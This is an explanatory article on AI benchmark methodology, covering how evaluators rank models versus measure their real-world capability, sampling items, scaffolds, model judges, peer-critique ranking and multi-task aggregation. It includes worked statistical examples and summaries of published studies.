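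Rankings are still useful earlier in the process. Uplift trials and expert panels are too slow to repeat for every model, while an automated benchmark can compare a new model with earlier ones in days. Anthropic says it may skip trials for models that don't advance the frontier. A false alarm at this stage leads to an unnecessary study, which can correct the error before release.

A missed alarm is worse than a false one, because the dangerous model may never be examined. Evaluators should therefore examine any model that is not clearly weaker than one they have already examined, even if the two are tied. The ranking also has to cover the particular danger, because a small model trained on biological data could rank near the bottom of a general leaderboard and still need the full set of biology tests.

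## Design choices that help one goal at the expense of the other

Suppose a company has $20,000 to test ten models, or $2,000 per model. It can give each model either 2,000 quick, automatically graded items at $1 each or 40 realistic, expert-graded tasks at $50 each. If a model solves half of them, the standard error is √(0.25/2,000) = 1.1 points for the quick items and √(0.25/40) = 7.9 points for the realistic tasks.

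Neither figure includes the gap between the test and real work. Suppose the gap is typically 15 points for the quick items and 5 for the realistic tasks.

| | 2,000 quick items | 40 realistic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one score | 1.1 points | 7.9 points |
| Typical gap between test and real work | 15 points | 5 points |
| Total error in the level | 15 points | 9 points |
| A 5-point lead, if the gap is the same for both models | 3.2 standard errors | 0.4 standard errors |
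| A 5-point lead, if the quick items' gap varies between the models by 6 points | 0.8 standard errors | 0.4 standard errors |

The realistic tasks better estimate how well a model would do at work. But the quick items are much better at ranking two models that are 5 points apart, provided that quick-item scores differ from performance at work by the same amount for both models, because that difference then cancels. With the realistic tasks, the company would need about 800 tasks per model, at a cost of $40,000 per model, before a 5-point lead equalled two standard errors. The table treats the two models' scores as independent, and pairing the items would help both designs.

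The quick items lose most of their advantage if the gap varies between the models by 6 points, and adding more of them wouldn't help. *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that real test items are not fully independent, so the quick items may also be less precise than the table suggests.

### Items that separate models or items that represent the work

Tasks that every model solves or every model fails don't help rank the models, but they are needed to measure how much of a job each model can do. Suppose a job consists of 100 tasks, of which all current models can do 60 and none can do 20. Model A can do 12 of the other 20 and model B can do 4, so A can do 72% of the job and B can do 64%. A test made up of only those 20 tasks would rank the models correctly with a fifth as many tasks, but A would score 60% and B 20%. These scores would understate how much of the job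 both models can do, especially B, and show A leading by 40 percentage points instead of 8.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on estimating a full benchmark's result from only some of its items. Some methods choose items by their content, and others use earlier models' results to find the most informative ones. Adaptive methods choose each item based on the model's answers so far, as some computerised exams do, or stop testing once a comparison is clear. On several popular benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the items gave results close to those of the full set. But no fraction is safe for every benchmark, and a subset that preserves the overall ranking may still distort the gaps between models or swap two models with close scores.

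Carefully selecting test items helps less than one might expect. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods of predicting full benchmark scores from at most 50 items per new model, using 19 benchmarks. The simplest method took the average score on a random sample of items. Using earlier models to learn how scores on the random sample relate to full scores reduced the average error by 37%, which was better than most of the methods that select items. But when the new models were better than all the earlier ones, most methods failed to beat the simple average. Mappings from benchmark scores to real-world results have the same problem with frontier models.

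The number of items may matter more than which ones an evaluator picks. *MINCE* (2026) uses seven earlier models to work out how many items a benchmark needs, then draws that many at random. On MMLU, its average error was a twelfth of that of tinyBenchmarks, a well-known method that selects items. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) instead chose items by the mental skills they require and predicted full scores on one leaderboard from only 0.25% of the items, with an average error of 3.2%. That is accurate enough to show roughly how well a model does, but the gaps between leading models are often smaller.

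Nearly all these methods are designed to reproduce the full benchmark's result, which may not be worth reproducing. If half of a benchmark's items test the same narrow skill, a subset that covers every skill equally will produce a different and perhaps better ranking. *EffiEval* (2025) makes this point about its own method, which selects items for coverage. Ling and colleagues call such changes repair rather than compression, and recommend validating a repaired benchmark as a new one. Anyone who has mapped the old scores to real-world results would have to redo the mapping.

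Questions that separate models well also tend to be sensitive to the evaluation setup. Across Parupudi's grid of 26 setups, 85% of the models got the typical question right in some setups and wrong in others. For the 100 questions that best separated the models, the figure was 96%. The correlation between how well a question separated models and how sensitive it was to the setup was 0.28. Some association is unavoidable, since a question that every model answers correctly in every setup can't separate models and isn't sensitive either.

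Choosing the most discriminating questions had a modest practical effect. On the full set of questions, four models ranked first in at least one setup. That number rose to an average of 5.1 with 100 random questions, and to 5.7 with the 100 most discriminating ones. Most of the extra instability came from using fewer questions, not from how Parupudi chose them.

### One standard setup or the best one for each model

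Running every model in the same scaffold with the same budget makes ranking easier, because effects that the scaffold has on all models equally cancel out in the comparison. Measuring a model's real-world capability often requires a setup that suits that model. A company that will spend weeks adapting its software to a model needs to know how well the model performs in such a setup, as does an evaluator worried about a determined attacker.

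Suppose model A scores 62% and model B scores 58% in a standard scaffold, but A scores 66% and B scores 74% when each has the best setup evaluators can find for it. The first ranking is right for someone who will use that scaffold, and the second is right for someone who can tune the setup to the model.

Comparing best-effort scores is difficult because evaluators seldom put the same effort into every model. They can reduce the problem by setting the same limits on hours, attempts and dollars for every model in advance. They should also choose the setup using tasks that aren't in the test. If they tried ten equally good setups on the test itself, and each score had an independent standard error of 2 points, the best score would be about 3 points too high on average.

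An evaluator who wants a standard setup also has to decide what to standardise. The models Parupudi tested answered 75% of the questions correctly in the main setup. On average, they answered 60% of the questions correctly under all orders of the options, 40% under all prompt templates, and 31% under all scoring methods. The order of the options, which evaluators often fix, mattered least in this grid.

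Train-before-test, the method of Zhang and colleagues, standardises preparation as well, which suits a comparison better than a claim about the released models.

### Fixed tasks or new ones

A fixed test lets evaluators compare a new model with every model that has already taken it. But the questions leak into training data, developers prepare their models for them, and eventually the benchmark saturates.

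New tasks avoid much of this, but they make scores from different dates hard to compare. Suppose model A scores 60% in January and model B scores 57% on new tasks in July. If the July tasks are harder, B may be the better model. An evaluator can check by running A on the July tasks too, provided A's developer hasn't withdrawn it. If A scores 50% on them, B leads by 7 points.

Whether a benchmark score shows how well a model does a real job depends largely on how the evaluator chooses new tasks. If a software firm draws 100 repairs at random from each quarter's work, and the same model's score drops from 60% to 50%, the work has probably become harder for the model, which the firm would want to know. If benchmark makers instead replace easy tasks with ones that current models fail, the new test will separate the models well, but its scores won't measure how well those models do any particular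 job.

Evaluators can keep a set of old tasks secret and add new tasks every few months. The old tasks make scores comparable over time. If models improve much faster on the old tasks than on new tasks of the same kind, some of the old ones have probably leaked.

### Programs, experts and model judges

A program grades quickly and applies the same rule to every model, but it can only grade work with checkable results. Experts can grade a much wider range of work. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on executives' decisions, treats human evaluation as the best way to assess open-ended work but acknowledges that another panel would produce different numbers. Newer models also become harder to add as the organisers lose access to the original experts. The experts' grades can be good evidence of how well models did at the time, but a ranking that combines grades from several panels may partly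 reflect who sat on each one.

Many evaluators use an AI model as the judge. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that carry out explicit checks before reaching a verdict. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), replacing the judge model is likely to change absolute grades more than it changes choices between two answers. Such choices are therefore a good basis for ranking models, but they don't show whether either answer is good.

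A judge can make many mistakes and still rank models correctly. Let b be the share of a model's answers that are good, p the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and q the share of bad answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is then

p × b + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 80% of bad ones. If 70% of model A's answers are good and 60% of model B's are, A's pass rate is 69% and B's is 62%. Both scores are slightly wrong, but the order is right. If B's bad answers are so convincing that the judge rejects only half of them, B's pass rate rises to 74% and it overtakes A.

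Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets 90 right and model B gets 85, including the 80 that the judge gets right. If the evaluator uses the judge's answers as the answer key, a model loses a point for each question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. A matches the key on the judge's 80 correct answers and on the 10 questions A gets wrong, so it scores 90. B matches the key on the same 80 and on the 15 questions B gets wrong, so it scores 95.

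A judge can agree with experts on most answers and still rank models in the wrong order. With 85% agreement, it could score one model 15 points too high and another 15 points too low, which in the worst case would reverse the order of two models nearly 30 points apart. Real judges usually do better than this, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU right, to grade the ten leading models on that test, the ranking changed considerably.

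Evaluators can correct a judge with a small number of expert grades. Suppose a judge passes 89% of 10,000 answers from one model. Experts pass 80% of another 400 answers, and the judge passes 88% of the same 400. The judge's pass rate for this model is about 8 points too high, so the corrected score is 81%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a related method that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate.

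This removes the bias but saves fewer expert grades than one might hope. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', adding the judge is worth at most as much as multiplying the number of expert grades by

1/(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.33. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the evaluated model gives good answers, which limits the factor to 2 however many answers the judge grades. In the example, if the judge agrees with the experts on no more than 80% of answers, the 400 expert grades can be worth at most 800. On real benchmarks, the factor was usually below 2, except when strong models judged much weaker ones.

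The limit is looser when grading answers is easier than producing them. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades could reduce the number of answers experts need to grade by a factor of up to 4. Dorner and colleagues also considered cleverer ways of choosing which answers the experts grade, but found that these rarely reduced the number by more than a factor of 2 for leading models.

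### Answers that people cannot fully check

Some mathematical answers are now so long or difficult that experts can't practically check them in full. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to rank models on such answers. Eight models each wrote one question and its answer in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other models looked for errors in both, and the researchers dropped the question if any objection held up. The other models then answered each remaining question, and the model that wrote it looked for a specific error in their answers, such as a false step or a claim with a counterexample.

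An answer counted as correct if nobody could show such an error. Other models judged each objection, and when they disagreed, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided. This took about 90 hours of human work. The researchers then used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each model's strength and each question's difficulty.

The resulting ranking agreed fairly well with those from three human-written mathematics contests (Kendall's tau of 0.66 to 0.71). The eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, so many pairs were easy to separate. More surprisingly, the ranking hardly changed when individual models, including GPT-3.5, replaced the human adjudicators. Checking one claimed error seems to be much easier than solving the problem, so a weaker model can still be a useful judge.

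The method ranks models but does not measure their absolute level of ability. Marro and colleagues set the average strength to zero by convention, so scores are only relative, and an answer that survives every objection may still contain an error that no model noticed. Stronger critics could find such errors later, so the researchers suggest rerunning the same questions as critics improve. The method also needs errors that someone can point to, so it suits mathematics and programming better than fields such as business strategy.

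### Combining different tasks into one ranking

A benchmark with many kinds of task represents real work better than one with a single kind, but models often rank differently on different tasks, and the evaluator has to combine the results. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates.

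Some benchmarks rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that each one wins. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks, so A ranks first. The evaluator then adds a weak model, C, which loses to B on every task but beats A on the two tasks A is bad at. B now ranks first, with a win rate of 70% to A's 60%, although neither model's performance on the tasks has changed.

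| Model | Rank on tasks 1–3 | Rank on tasks 4–5 | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 6 of 10 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 7 of 10 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 of 10 |

B is now first, even though neither A nor B has changed and A still beats B on three of the five tasks. Choosing another formula can't remove every problem of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with at least three voters and three candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet three reasonable conditions in every case. The conditions are that no single voter dictates the result, that the result respects any unanimous preference, and that the order of two candidates doesn't depend on a third.

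Adding another model doesn't change the other models' average scores, but ranking by average gives more influence to tasks on which the models' scores differ more. Suppose A scores 80% on one yes-or-no task and 50% on another, while B scores 60% and 65%. A leads on average by 65% to 62.5%. If random labels replace half of the first task's answer key, A's score on it falls to 65% and B's to 55%. The models' order on each task is the same as before, but B now leads on average by 60% to 57.5%.

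Zhang and Hardt measured how much model rankings differ across the tasks in real benchmarks and how much irrelevant changes of these kinds could alter the overall ranking. The two measures correlated at 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. On GLUE, whose language tasks are similar to one another, adding random labels reversed the order of 11% of model pairs in the worst case they found, compared with 54% on the more varied Open LLM Leaderboard.

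These figures come from a search for the most disruptive change, which could scramble nearly all of a task's labels. When the search had to leave at least half the labels intact, the figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%, so ordinary changes would probably have a smaller effect. Pooling benchmarks can still make a ranking more reliable, as it did for the agent benchmarks, but the ranking depends on how much weight each task gets.

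A buyer can often set the weights according to the mix of work it does. If 70% of a firm's work resembles the first task in the example and 30% resembles the second, A's weighted score is 71% and B's is 61.5%. A firm with the opposite mix would prefer B, so a benchmark that covers varied work should publish the score for each type of task alongside any overall ranking.

### Choices that serve both goals

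The company with $20,000 could split its budget between the two tests, buying 1,000 quick items and 20 realistic tasks for each model. If each of the ten models gets different realistic tasks, the 200 tasks are enough to estimate the average difference between the two tests to within about 3.5 points. The company can then adjust every quick score by that difference, much as evaluators use expert grades to correct a judge's scores.

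If the quick items' gap is the same for all models, the total error in each model's level is about 6 points, compared with 9 for the realistic tasks alone, and a 5-point lead on the quick items is still 2.2 standard errors. If the gap varies between models by 6 points, the error in the level rises to about 8 points and the same lead is only 0.8 standard errors. In that case, the mixed design improves the level estimate but doesn't make the ranking reliable. Writing 200 realistic tasks would also cost more than writing 40, and the budget doesn't include that difference.

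Wider coverage also helps both goals. If a test includes easy, medium and hard tasks in the proportions found in the actual work, its average score can measure how capable a model is at that work, while the tasks on which models perform differently determine their ranking. Running each model in several scaffolds also helps both goals, and evaluators can often make room for the extra runs by using fewer tasks per scaffold.

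Publishing the result for each item takes almost no extra work once the test is over. Other people can then compare models on the same items, remove faulty items, or give more weight to items that resemble their own work. If a benchmark is secret, its developers can publish the passes and failures with a short description of each item, without revealing the questions.

### What the documentation should say

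*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al.) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 people who develop or use AI models and benchmarks. One criterion is that the documentation should explain how to interpret the score and how not to. Under other criteria, the benchmark should report the scores that humans and random guessing would get, and the uncertainty in the results. Most of the benchmarks did not report statistical significance, and most did not make their results easy to replicate.

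A general warning about limitations isn't enough, because the evidence a reader needs depends on the claim.

| What to report | For an ordering claim | For a level claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The kind of task on which the ranking holds | The real work they represent and how the makers sampled it |
| Models | Those compared, with dates | Those used to fit the mapping, with their range of scores |
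| Setup | What was the same for every model | How much effort went into elicitation |
| Error | The smallest lead that establishes an order | The prediction error for a new model |
| Outside check | Agreement with rankings from other tests and setups | The measured criterion and who judged it |

The documentation for a hypothetical benchmark of software repairs might state that it ranks models on repairs to open-source Python projects in one named scaffold, and that a lead of less than 4 points doesn't establish which model is better. It might add that, for models that score between 20% and 90%, the share of repairs that project maintainers accept is about 10 points lower than the score, give or take 16 points. It should also state that the makers have no evidence about other programming languages, unsupervised work or models that score above 90%.
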